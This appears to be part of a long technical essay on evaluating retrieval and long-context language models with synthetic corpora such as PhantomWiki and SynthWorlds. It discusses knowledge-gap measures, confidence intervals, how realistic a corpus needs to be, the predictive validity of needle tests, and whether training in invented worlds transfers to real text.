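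Scores fell least with agentic search as the world grew. Between 50 and 5,000 people, GPT-4o's score dropped by less than two points, Llama's by about five, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's by more than seven. In the smallest world, however, GPT-4o scored 12 points higher when it could read all the documents at once than when it searched.

The fourth model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, shows why testing under one condition is not enough. It scored 52.4 in the smallest world with the whole corpus in the prompt, about the same as GPT-4o, but only 5.5 as an agent. Gong and colleagues attribute the low score to its poor tool calling. A tester who ran only the agentic condition might have concluded that the model could not reason about family relations.

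### The same questions with real and invented names

PhantomWiki has no real-world counterpart, so its scores cannot show how much familiar names would have helped. The paired questions in SynthWorlds can. Gu and colleagues define the *knowledge advantage gap* as

KA = P_R − P_S

where P_R is a model's performance with the real names and P_S its performance with the invented ones. A positive gap means that the model does better when its parametric knowledge applies.

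| Condition | GPT-5-mini, real | GPT-5-mini, invented | Gap | Gemini 2.0 Flash, real | Gemini, invented | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| One-step RAG | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 37.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 |
| Retrieval alternating with reasoning | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 | 46.8 | 38.3 | 8.5 |
| Needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 | 75.4 | 80.3 | −4.9 |

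In the third condition, the model writes one step of its reasoning, the system uses that step as the next search query, and the two alternate for up to ten rounds. This method is less flexible than agentic search because the model doesn't choose its own queries, but it can still follow a chain from one document to the next.

Compared with the closed-book condition, one-step RAG widened the gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini. Alternating retrieval with reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points, respectively. The gap disappeared or reversed when the models received the needed documents.

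The increases in the gap are the least certain of these results. If the four scores behind each change are independent, the margin of error is about 4 points. Both reductions exceed that, but the increase of 4.0 is borderline and the increase of 1.3 could easily be chance. Two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, also had larger gaps with one-step RAG, by 5.3 and 1.7 points, but this adds only modest support because they answered the same questions about the same corpus.

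Marking could contribute to the reversal, in addition to the interference from stored facts that Gu and colleagues suspect. A real person or place often has several accepted names, and a model may answer with one that is missing from the answer key, while an invented entity has only the name used in the documents. If this happens, the real-name scores are slightly too low in every condition.

### Why the gap points to retrieval

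When the needed documents were in the prompt, the models answered at least as well with invented names as with real ones, so the invented names themselves did not make the reasoning harder. But the searches found fewer of the needed documents with invented names. With one-step RAG, the first five results contained 56% of them for the real names and 45% for the invented ones, for both models. Alternating retrieval with reasoning raised these figures to 59% and 52% for GPT-5-mini, and to 61% and 58% for Gemini. The gap in F1 fell most for Gemini, whose searches now found almost as many of the needed documents with invented names as with real ones.

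The search system, HippoRAG 2, uses a language model to extract names and facts from the documents and build an index. Gu and colleagues suggest that such systems may work less well on unfamiliar material. That would affect a company with its own product names and jargon, even if the model answering the questions handles the text well.

Memory can also make up for a failed search. Suppose a search finds everything needed for 40% of the questions with real names but only 30% of those with invented names. The model answers 90% of these correctly in both worlds. For the remaining questions, it can recall the answer 20% of the time if the names are real and never if they are invented. The scores are then:

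- real names: 0.40 × 90 + 0.60 × 20 = 48
- invented names: 0.30 × 90 = 27

The gap is 21 points, of which 9 come from the better search and 12 from memory. If the same model could recall 20% of all answers without documents, its closed-book gap would have been 20 points. The gap then grows from 20 to 21 points even though memory contributes only 12 points instead of 20. A wider gap alone therefore does not establish Gu and colleagues' claim that one-step RAG "reinforces models' reliance on parametric knowledge".

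In the link-following task, GPT-5-mini did better when pages had real names, an advantage that better retrieval would not remove. Given only the links, it succeeded on 50.8% of the pairs of pages with real names and 19.8% of those with invented names. Adding the text of the pages raised these rates to 52.3% and 30.6%. The text added about 11 points with invented names and less than two with real names, but a gap of 21.7 points remained.

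The agent's written reasoning suggests that it kept using what it already knew. With real names and no page text, GPT-5-mini mentioned something in 48% of its steps that it had not yet seen on any page. With the text, it still did so in 35%.

### Reading a low score or a small gap

On its own, GPT-5-mini's score of 24.4 with one-step RAG and invented names could be due to hard questions, a failed search or missing background knowledge. The model scored 90.1 when given the needed documents, so the difficulty of the questions isn't the main cause. It scored 49.8 with real names and the same kind of search, so about half the loss would remain even if the names were familiar.

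PhantomWiki lacks the comparison with real names but can still separate some causes of wrong answers. A model that answers wrongly with every article in its prompt may have reasoned badly or overlooked an article. Supplying only the needed articles would help to tell these apart.

The knowledge advantage gap can shrink because a model got worse. When gpt-oss-20b switched from one-step RAG to alternating retrieval with reasoning, its gap fell from 20.8 to 12.3 points because its score with real names fell from 41.0 to 30.7, while its score with invented names fell only from 20.2 to 18.4. Gu and colleagues explain that the model had trouble following the required format.

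Weak models can have small gaps for a similar reason. *PhantomEnvironments* includes the most recent SynthWorlds results, for four small models released in 2024 and 2025. In agentic search, before any extra training, Llama-3.2-3B scored 8.6 with real names and 3.8 with invented ones, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 23.6 and 15.6. Llama's gap is smaller (4.8 points against 8.0), but it loses more than half its score with invented names, while Qwen loses about a third. A tester should therefore report both scores along with the gap.

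Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of late 2026 on either PhantomWiki or SynthWorlds. Guessing them from the old results would be unwise, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations behind. The closest recent evidence comes from *MExAS*, which tests GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on large document collections. All three did significantly worse when they had to search for the relevant documents than when they were given them. So search still lowers strong agents' scores when a task requires them to find everything, although this does not show how they would do on PhantomWiki's family trees.

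### Comparing two models on the same questions

A score from 500 questions is an estimate, because another 500 questions would give a slightly different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger imaginary set. With a generator, the tester can actually draw from that larger set by producing more questions of the same kind.

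The *standard error* measures how much an average would typically vary from sample to sample. For answers marked right or wrong, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the proportion correct and n the number of questions. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it is a 95% confidence interval. For fractional marks such as F1, this formula gives an upper limit, and the tester can calculate the exact value from the spread of the marks.

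Suppose model A gets 60% of 500 questions right and model B gets 50%. Their standard errors are 2.19 and 2.24 points. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.19² + 2.24²) = 3.1 points. If they answered the same questions, some of the luck is shared, because an easy set helps both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the standard error becomes

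√(2.19² + 2.24² − 2 × 0.5 × 2.19 × 2.24) = 2.2 points

Without pairing, the 95% interval for the difference is 10 ± 6.1 points. With pairing it is 10 ± 4.3.

With these figures, both models are right on about 211 questions and both are wrong on 161. Only A is right on 89, and only B on 39. The difference between their scores depends only on these last 128 questions, because the models agree on the other 372. This agreement is why pairing halves the variance here, which would otherwise take twice as many questions. Pairing only requires keeping each model's mark for every question.

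The knowledge advantage gap benefits in the same way, because each question has a real and an invented version, but comparisons between worlds of different sizes usually don't. Gong and colleagues, for example, generated new people and questions for each size, so no question in the 50-person world corresponds to one in the 500-person world. They gave no error bars for GPT-4o's fall from 50.7 to 41.0, because running it on all three worlds of each size was too expensive. If each score comes from a single world and the questions are independent, the margin of error on the fall is about 6 points. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

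*BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) avoids the problem by using nested collections. It takes the documents of EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the invented company described earlier, and increases the collection by a quarter at each stage while keeping everything from the stage before, so testers can run the same questions at every size. A PhantomWiki tester could do something similar by adding families who have no friends among the original people. The existing answers would stay correct for questions that start from a name, but a question about birdwatchers would need a new answer key, because some of the new people might watch birds.

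Asking each question several times and averaging the marks also reduces noise. In an example from Miller where the difficulty of the questions is evenly spread, asking each one twice cuts the variance by a third. Doubling the number of independent questions requires the same number of answers but cuts the variance by half. When new questions take almost no effort to produce, adding them is usually better than repeating existing ones.

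Miller also advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, just to make scores steadier. Without randomness, a model that would get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one it would get right 40% of the time it always gets wrong. Its answers no longer change between runs, but the differences between questions grow. In one of Miller's examples, this triples the part of the variance that repeated answers cannot remove.

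### How many worlds to generate

Questions about the same world are not fully independent, because they draw on the same articles and the same network of friends, and an unusually complicated family can make many of them harder. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how similar the scores within each group are. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering roughly tripled the standard error for Anthropic's models, from 0.44 points with the usual formula to 1.34.

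If each world has m questions and the marks of any two questions in a world have correlation ρ, Miller's formula implies that n questions are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 looks too small to matter, but it applies to every pair of questions in the world. The table shows the effect for 1,500 questions and a score of 50%:

| Worlds | Questions per world | Equivalent independent questions | 95% margin |
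|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 250 | ±6.2 points |
| 10 | 150 | 602 | ±4.0 points |
| 30 | 50 | 1,007 | ±3.1 points |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 | ±2.5 points |

Adding questions to the same three worlds hardly helps. With this correlation, even a million questions would be equivalent to no more than 300 independent ones, because the effective number of questions cannot exceed the number of worlds divided by ρ.

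The right value of ρ depends on the generator, the world's size and the model, but PhantomWiki's published results give a rough idea. Gemini 1.5 Flash with step-by-step prompting scored 34.6 in the 50-person worlds, with a standard error of 2.4 across three worlds. This implies a standard deviation of about 4.2 points between worlds, whereas 500 independent questions would produce at most 2.1. The excess corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.006. Other rows of the same results show no excess, and three worlds are too few to measure it well. A pilot run with ten or twenty small worlds would give a better estimate.

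With so few worlds, the standard error is also unreliable, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 for a 95% interval is too small. For three worlds, it should be 4.3. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 52.4 with a standard error of 2.6, so its 95% interval runs from about 41 to 64. Gong and colleagues name GPT-4o as the best model in the smallest worlds, although its score of 50.7 is below DeepSeek's in their own table. With intervals this wide, we can't tell which model was better.

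The simplest sound method is to calculate one score per world and treat those scores as the data, as Gong and colleagues did. To compare two models, the tester runs both on the same worlds, subtracts one score from the other in each world, and calculates the standard error of the differences. Subtracting means that a world that is hard for both models has little effect on the comparison. Thirty small PhantomWiki worlds take less than a minute to generate, though each needs its own search index if the test involves retrieval.

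SynthWorlds has only one pair of corpora. Its confidence intervals show how much the scores might vary with different questions about those corpora, but not with different facts or invented names. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that a different corpus might give different results. Building the pair cost $372 in model fees, and they estimate that a less strict check for recognisable subjects would bring this closer to $200. Ten pairs would therefore cost a few thousand dollars to build, plus the cost of running the models on them.

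Comparing many models also makes false findings more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, at least one pair may well appear to differ by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and recommends correcting for the number of comparisons. The Python library *evalci* (2026) does these calculations.

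A final check is to compare two sets of answers from the same model, so that the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. A tester with a generator can repeat it on many fresh sets of worlds. If much more than 5% of the comparisons come out significant, the error bars are too narrow.

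## How much realism a synthetic corpus needs

Error bars show whether one model really did better than another on an invented corpus, but not whether it would do better on real documents. That depends on the test's *predictive validity*, or how well its scores predict scores on the real task it stands for. The evidence only partly supports the idea that a more realistic corpus predicts better, because some very artificial tests have predicted real results well and others hardly at all.

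### What real collections contain

Most synthetic corpora lack features found in the web and other archives written by many people over the years. Each missing feature could change a different result.

| Feature of real collections | What most synthetic corpora have instead | Result it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Rare topics | An article of similar form and length for every entity | Search scores for things the collection barely covers |
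| Uneven repetition | Each fact in one or two places | How often a search finds a popular fact |
| Near-duplicates | None, unless the tester adds them | The share of needed documents among the top results |
| Conflicting and unreliable sources | Only true documents | Accuracy when sources disagree |
| Ambiguous names | One person per name | Scores on long chains, where one wrong person spoils the rest |
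| Varied style | Stock sentences, or one model's prose | Reading scores, and the comparison of keyword with vector search |
| Facts left implicit | Every fact in a plain sentence | Reading scores, even with the needed documents supplied |

Leaving out a feature of real documents, such as the repetition of facts, can make a test too hard as well as too easy. Popular facts appear on many web pages, so a search that misses most of those pages may still find one. Suppose a search has a 10% chance of finding any given page, independently of the others. If 20 pages state a fact, the search finds at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. In a PhantomWiki world, only one article states a person's job, so the same search has a 10% chance of finding it. A test in that world therefore gives a fair estimate of how often the search finds obscure facts but underestimates how often it finds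 popular ones.

Unique names make a test too easy. If people in a real collection share names and a model picks the wrong person at one step in ten, it follows a four-step chain correctly only 66% of the time (0.9^4). The same model could score 100% on a synthetic collection where every name is unique.

Leaving some features out of a synthetic corpus could also change which system ranks first. In the RAGStress experiments, for example, contradictory documents hurt some retrieval systems far more than others. That difference would not appear in a corpus where every document is true.

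### How model-written text differs from human writing

Having a language model write the documents adds some variety, but less than human authors would. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) measured patterns in real notes from a US agency that helps people with housing, sampled facts about invented clients to match, and had GPT-5.2 write the prose. They then compared 3,137 generated notes with 62,901 real ones.

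A classifier could still distinguish generated notes from real ones almost perfectly. Its AUC was 0.966, which means that, given one random note of each kind, it would identify the generated one 96.6% of the time. The invented clients also varied less than real ones. Lin and colleagues counted a real client as covered if a client in the sample had a similar enough history. The 54 invented clients with several notes covered 4.3% of the real ones, while 54 randomly chosen real clients covered 18.6% of the rest. A test on the generated notes would therefore leave out many unusual cases. The notes were still useful, since a classifier trained on them to identify a client's most urgent need scored 83% as high as one trained on real notes.

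Instruction training may be one cause of the sameness. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took the openings of published stories from three sources with different styles, gave them to four versions of OLMo, an open model, and compared the continuations with the originals. Human authors dwell on one topic and then jump to another. For stories from *The New Yorker*, this unevenness was 8% lower than in the originals when the model had no instruction training, and 15% lower after the first stage of that training. By the last stage, the differences in style between the three sources had shrunk by more than 90%.

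*Narrative Flattening* covers only fiction, but a builder who asks one such model for an email, a report and a chat message may also get documents that are too similar. This would fit the unusually high similarity between documents in EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the invented company described earlier.

Generated sentences also tend to be short. Rohrbacher, Nieth and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds*, found averages of 11 to 17 words per sentence in stories by four models, compared with 25 in English and 27 in German fiction by people. Most of the human fiction dates from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so part of the difference may reflect its age. If the difference also holds for factual documents, facts may be easier for a model to extract from generated prose than from real prose. The content of the English stories differed too. In their openings, GPT-4.1 devoted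 47% of its sentences to mood and atmosphere, while human authors devoted about 19%.

### Hiding a sentence in a long text

Most of the evidence on predictive validity comes from tests of long prompts. In a *needle-in-a-haystack* test, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text on other subjects and asks the model for the information in that sentence. The test is easy to build at any length, but *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is easy to spot because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that the task represents real tasks poorly.

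Later tests made the task harder in different ways:

- RULER has 13 tasks. According to *Jamba-1.5* (2024), eight of them hide one or more needles. The others ask the model to follow a chain of variables, find the most common words, or answer questions whose passages lie among random ones. *RULER* (2024) reports that 17 models had perfect scores on the ordinary needle test, but almost all did worse on the other tasks as the text grew.
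- BABILong, by Kuratov and colleagues (2024), scatters the facts of the short bAbI stories through a long unrelated text, so the model has to find several sentences and combine them.
- NoLiMa avoids shared words between the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden.

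Results on the NoLiMa benchmark show how much leaving a fact implicit can matter. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 36.7% on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000. On a question-answering task in the same experiment, the model's score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

Real documents leave out facts that readers already know, which an invented world can't easily copy. A model can know from its training that the Semper Opera House is in Dresden, but it can't know where an invented building is unless another document gives the location. A builder can still leave out facts that follow from common knowledge. For example, an article could mention that Cora "sat up all night with her newborn son" without stating that she is a mother. But the builder needs to check that each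 such sentence supports only the intended conclusion.

### What the simple tests predict

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how well synthetic tests predict results on more practical tasks, such as summarising legal documents, answering questions about novels and citing sources. It used Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which compares how two tests rank the same models. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a ρ of about 0 means they are unrelated.

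Yen and colleagues conclude that simple synthetic tasks are poor predictors of performance on practical ones. Across 35 models given prompts of 128,000 tokens, no synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8 with the practical tasks. The original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any practical task, and the average RULER score's correlations were all below 0.85.

They trace much of the problem to most models getting either nearly everything or nearly nothing right on the needle test. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B both scored 100 at the full length. When they had to answer questions and cite the supporting passages, GPT-4o scored 44.3 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9.

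Gemini 1.5 Pro had the opposite result. It scored only 36.2 on the needle test but 71.1 on questions with retrieved passages, slightly more than GPT-4o. One possible explanation comes from *Jamba-1.5*, which reports that a Gemini Pro model often refused or failed to answer RULER's questions. Scores on a strange task may therefore partly measure how often a model attempts it.

The RULER tasks that surround the needle with similar ones were better predictors of scores on other tasks. HotpotQA predicted them better still when Yen and colleagues filled the prompt with real passages retrieved for the question, and its scores rose almost linearly with scores on questions about novels. The kind of distractor also matters within a single test. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors chosen by a search lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones.

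HELMET's practical tasks are also an imperfect standard. The novels' original names are replaced to make recall harder, and some types of task correlate only weakly with one another. A single correlation with "real performance" therefore depends on which real tasks the tester includes.

### Invented biographies as a predictor

The obvious way to keep a needle from standing out is to hide it among similar text. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this in LongBioBench, where a program fills the whole prompt with biographies of invented people, about 1,250 of them in the longest prompts. Each biography has six sentences, such as "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." The questions range from a single person's hobby to the difference between two people's ages.

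LongBioBench scores had a correlation of 0.853 with HELMET scores across the 12 models that had both, compared with 0.559 for RULER. LongBioBench's basic biographies are as formulaic as PhantomWiki's articles, so natural prose can't explain the high correlation.

Yang and colleagues also tested three features that can make synthetic tasks too easy.

Some models found numbers, in this case birth dates, more reliably than universities or hobbies. A few were better at calculating the age difference between two people, which requires finding both ages first, than at simply finding two facts of mixed kinds. Many of RULER's needles are numbers, so the benchmark may overstate how well such models find other information.

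**Text that does not fit its surroundings.** The researchers placed the biographies the model needed in a collection of essays, then compared its scores with those it got when the needed biographies were among other biographies. When the model had to find one fact, it scored 7.9% lower among biographies than among essays. The gap grew to 28.3% and then 88.9% in harder versions with more facts to find.

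A synthetic corpus with too few distractors can make a test too easy. One experiment kept the length fixed and varied how many of the surrounding biographies contained the same kind of fact as the answer. The model did worse as that number rose.

Replacing the biographies with essays also reduced the number of distractors by removing every competing hobby and birthplace, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of ill-fitting text. The third experiment is better evidence because its surrounding text always consists of biographies. It suggests that distractors account for at least part of the gap. Both experiments used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-1M.

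### How much twelve models can show

A correlation over 12 models is uncertain, and Fisher's method gives a rough idea of how uncertain. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so their errors are lopsided near the top of the scale. The method first converts the correlation r to

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. For r = 0.853, z is 1.267, and for 12 models the standard error is 1/√9 = 0.333. The 95% interval for z is 1.267 ± 1.96 × 0.333, or 0.614 to 1.920. Converting these limits back gives correlations between 0.55 and 0.96.

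The same calculation for RULER's 0.559 gives an interval from −0.02 to 0.86. The two intervals overlap widely, but that doesn't settle whether LongBioBench predicts better. Both correlations use the same models and HELMET scores, so the answer also depends on how strongly LongBioBench and RULER correlate with each other. The difference between their correlations with HELMET is about 1.7 standard errors if they correlate at 0.6, short of the usual threshold of 1.96, and about 2.2 if they correlate at 0.8. LongBioBench is probably the better predictor, but 12 models are too few to establish this.

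Testing more models would narrow the interval around 0.853, but slowly. With 50 models, it would still run from 0.75 to 0.91. The formula also treats the models as independent, but 10 of the 18 that Yang and colleagues tested belong to or derive from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families. Related models tend to have similar strengths, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

### Simple probes that predicted well

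An experiment by Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) seems to contradict HELMET. *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* splits work with long texts into five skills and builds a synthetic probe for each. In the simplest probe, a program hides labelled questions ("needles") in unrelated documents, and the model has to find and answer particular ones. Across 11 open models, scores on this probe had a rank correlation of 0.95 with average scores on three real benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 both for a probe with deliberately similar needles and for one that required calculation. It was only 0.17 for Oolong-synth, an existing synthetic test of combining information from across a long text.

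| Synthetic test | Compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBioBench | HELMET | 12 | 0.853 | 0.55 to 0.96 |
| RULER | HELMET | 12 | 0.559 | −0.02 to 0.86 |
| Needle probe | Average of three real benchmarks | 11 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.99 |
| Oolong-synth | Average of three real benchmarks | 11 | 0.17 | −0.48 to 0.70 |

The intervals are approximate, especially for the rank correlations in the last two rows.

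The needle probe has the same ill-fitting text that critics of needle tests complain about, so this feature alone can't explain why the original test predicted poorly. The original test was probably too easy. Many models had perfect scores on it, while scores on the probe ranged from 5% to 74%. If two models both score 100% on a test, it can't predict which will do better elsewhere.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) give an example of this problem in *CoPE*. They trained three variants of one small model that differ only in how they represent word positions. With 64,000 tokens of text, all three scored above 99% on RULER's needle task, but their HELMET averages were 50.7, 52.9 and 58.7. At 256,000 tokens, the needle task was hard enough that scores ranged from 57% to 78.5%, and the variant that scored highest on it also scored highest on HELMET.

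A difficult synthetic task does not necessarily predict results on real benchmarks either. Oolong-synth may have predicted poorly because the three real benchmarks rarely require the kind of aggregation it tests, or because the models' scores on it were too close together. The correlation alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

The high correlations of the other probes also need caution. Xiao and colleagues list probe scores only for models that belong to or derive from the Qwen family, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models in a family usually do better on many tasks, so part of the agreement may reflect size. This sample cannot show how well the probe separates models of similar ability, which a buyer choosing between two strong models from different companies needs to know.

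### Ranking search systems without human judges

Research on search engines offers more evidence and compares more systems. The US standards institute NIST ran an annual competition in which research groups submitted search systems and human assessors graded the passages those systems returned. In *SynDL*, Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 instead of human assessors to grade 637,063 query-passage pairs across 1,988 queries. They then compared the resulting ranking of 37 systems with the official one.

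Agreement between the two rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.857. τ is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 37 systems form 666 pairs, so the rankings disagreed on about 48 of them, or 7%.

In *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024) also generated the queries. They gave language models real passages, asked for a query that each passage would answer, and had experts discard the unsuitable ones. With generated queries and GPT-4's grades, the ranking of 31 systems again agreed with the human ranking at τ = 0.857. With human grades for the same queries, τ was 0.815.

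When the researchers took the shortcut of counting only the passage each query was based on as relevant, τ fell to 0.157, so only about 58% of pairs of systems were in the right order. Other passages also answered the queries, and systems were penalized for retrieving them. A builder who writes a question from one document and treats that document as the only source of the answer risks the same error. A complete list of facts, like PhantomWiki's, avoids this error.

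#### The same order, different scores

GPT-4 agreed with the assessors much less on individual passages than on the ranking of systems. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 on real queries and 0.26 on generated ones. Random errors in single grades have little effect on the ranking because they average out over many passages. An error that raises every system's score by the same amount does not change the order.

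In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) estimated that grading by GPT-4 raised NDCG by 0.207. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the most relevant passages near the top. If human grades gave two systems 0.45 and 0.40, GPT-4's would give them roughly 0.66 and 0.61. Someone choosing between them would still pick the better one, but someone who requires at least 0.6 before using a system would wrongly accept both.

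The ranking of systems is reliable only if the judge is equally lenient with all of them. GPT-4 slightly favoured systems that used GPT models. The estimated preference was 0.018 on NDCG, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.032 on a second measure of ranking quality. A bias of this size could reverse the order of two systems with similar scores but would rarely move a weak system to the top. The estimates come from a single collection with 82 queries.

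Every type of system also scored higher on generated queries than on real ones, perhaps partly because of their wording. GPT-4's queries averaged 10.7 words, compared with 5.8 for the real ones, and a longer query gives a search system more information.

All the passages in these experiments were real. The results therefore support using generated questions and machine grading to rank systems, but they do not show that a ranking on invented documents would match one on real documents.

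### What a bare test can isolate

Realism matters most when a test is used to choose a system. A company wants to know how a model will handle its own files, with their duplicates, jargon and outdated reports, and a test without these features may favour the wrong model. But when a model fails on such files, the tester often can't tell which feature caused the failure, and usually needs simpler material to find out.

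Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used very unrealistic text in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put thousands of irrelevant tokens between each problem's information and its question. Separately, they asked the model to repeat the information word for word, to check that it could still find it. With about 30,000 tokens of essays in between, Llama-3.1-8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 exam problems exactly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

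The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o's accuracy on school arithmetic problems still fell from 87.8% to 80.8%, though a Gemini model's rose by 6.2 points. No real document looks like this, but ordinary documents could not have separated the effect of length from that of distraction.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, ran a similarly artificial test on stronger models. The model receives a long list of words and has to find a run of neighbouring words in alphabetical order. The words are either random strings of letters or come from real documents. In some versions the list also contains eight decoys, which are runs with one pair of words out of order. These are the percentages of correct answers, with each model's reasoning set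 to high:

| Version | Opus 4.6, random | Opus 4.6, real | GPT-5.4, random | GPT-5.4, real | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random | Gemini 3.1 Pro, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys | 97 | 61 | 62 | 36 | 43 | 6 |
| Decoys scattered through the list | 1 | 49 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 11 |
| Decoys grouped near the answer | 98 | 93 | 70 | 68 | 64 | 56 |

All three models did better with random strings when there were no decoys, but better with real words when there were scattered decoys, in some cases by a wide margin. So no fixed correction would turn a score on artificial material into one on real material. The real lists were also longer (up to 365,000 tokens, compared with 128,000), and the runs to find had six to ten words instead of five, so the source of the words is not the only difference within each row.

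The comparison between scattered and grouped decoys is cleaner. With random strings, moving the same kind of decoy closer to the answer raised Opus 4.6's score from 1% to 98%. This suggests that the models could recognise a decoy but struggled to check candidates scattered across a long list. Part of the difficulty was the limit of 16,000 output tokens, which caused most failures. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the version without decoys from 62% to 92%.

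A generator lets a tester add realism one feature at a time, starting with unique names and stock sentences, then adding shared names, reworded copies, contradictions and implicit facts, while keeping the underlying facts and questions the same wherever possible. If adding a feature lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the simpler corpus is enough to rank the models. If it changes their order, the corpus needs that feature whenever the real documents have it. The questions also need to be hard enough that no model scores close to 100%, since a realistic corpus that is easy for every model would be as uninformative as the original needle test.

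## Whether skills learned in invented worlds carry over to real text

Comparing rankings shows whether two tests order models the same way, but researchers can also check whether training on one improves results on the other. If training only in an invented world improves a model's performance on real documents, the two must require some of the same skills. The invented facts don't help answer real questions, so the improvement must come from something else the model learned.

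### Practice on puzzles and small worlds

In March 2026, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* reported such an experiment with four small models and several kinds of rule-generated questions. The researchers used *reinforcement learning*. The model answers each question several times, a program scores every attempt against the answer key, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The size of the push for attempt i depends on how its score R_i compares with the other attempts at the same question:

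A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R)

If two of four attempts score 1 and two score 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all four fail, the model learns nothing from the question. A training set therefore needs some easy questions as well as hard ones.

Each model trained on one of four question sets and then answered 500 questions from each of five benchmarks, including HotpotQA, MuSiQue and the half of SynthWorlds that uses real names. One training set had 10,000 questions about 31 PhantomWiki worlds of 25 people each. Each prompt contained all 25 articles from a world, so the model didn't have to search. The other three sets contained arithmetic word problems, puzzles about family trees, and puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth.

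After training on PhantomWiki, the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, raised its F1 scores by between 56% and 131%, depending on the benchmark. These gains are relative to low starting scores. On MuSiQue, for example, the model had scored 14, so doubling its score would add only 14 points.

All four kinds of practice helped, which makes the result more impressive but also harder to interpret. Neither arithmetic problems nor puzzles about liars contain encyclopedia articles, so the models may have learned something general, such as working through a problem in order and keeping track of intermediate results. That would still be a real skill, but it would be little evidence of whether PhantomWiki in particular resembles real documents.

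Some evidence concerns the models' reasoning. MuSiQue includes the correct answer to each intermediate step of its questions. As training went on, more of these answers appeared in the models' written reasoning, although training rewarded only final answers. The models also improved on new PhantomWiki worlds and on questions with more steps than any in their training.

However, models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, which started from higher scores, improved less consistently. Size may not be the reason, because memory limits meant the researchers trained these models with fewer attempts per question. Training on real questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue or a similar benchmark also worked better than training on PhantomWiki.

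### Ruling out better formatting

A model can score higher without reasoning better. The scoring program reads only the text between two tags that mark the final answer, so a model that omits the tags scores zero however well it reasons. To measure this effect, the researchers trained the same models with a reward for using the tags, regardless of the text between them.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, tags only | MuSiQue, before | MuSiQue, tags only |
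|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 38 | 14 | 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59 | 64 | 34 | 35 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 48 | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 43 | 4 | 20 |

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tags account for much of the improvement. The paper concludes that the other three models already used the tags properly, so all of their improvement must come from learning to combine facts.

That reading is fair for Qwen3-0.6B but too strong for Qwen3-1.7B. Rewarding the tags raised the larger model's HotpotQA score by 5 points, and practising arithmetic raised it by 7. The standard error of each score is about 2 points, so the 5-point gain could be chance, but the effect of rewarding the tags could also account for most of the 7-point gain.

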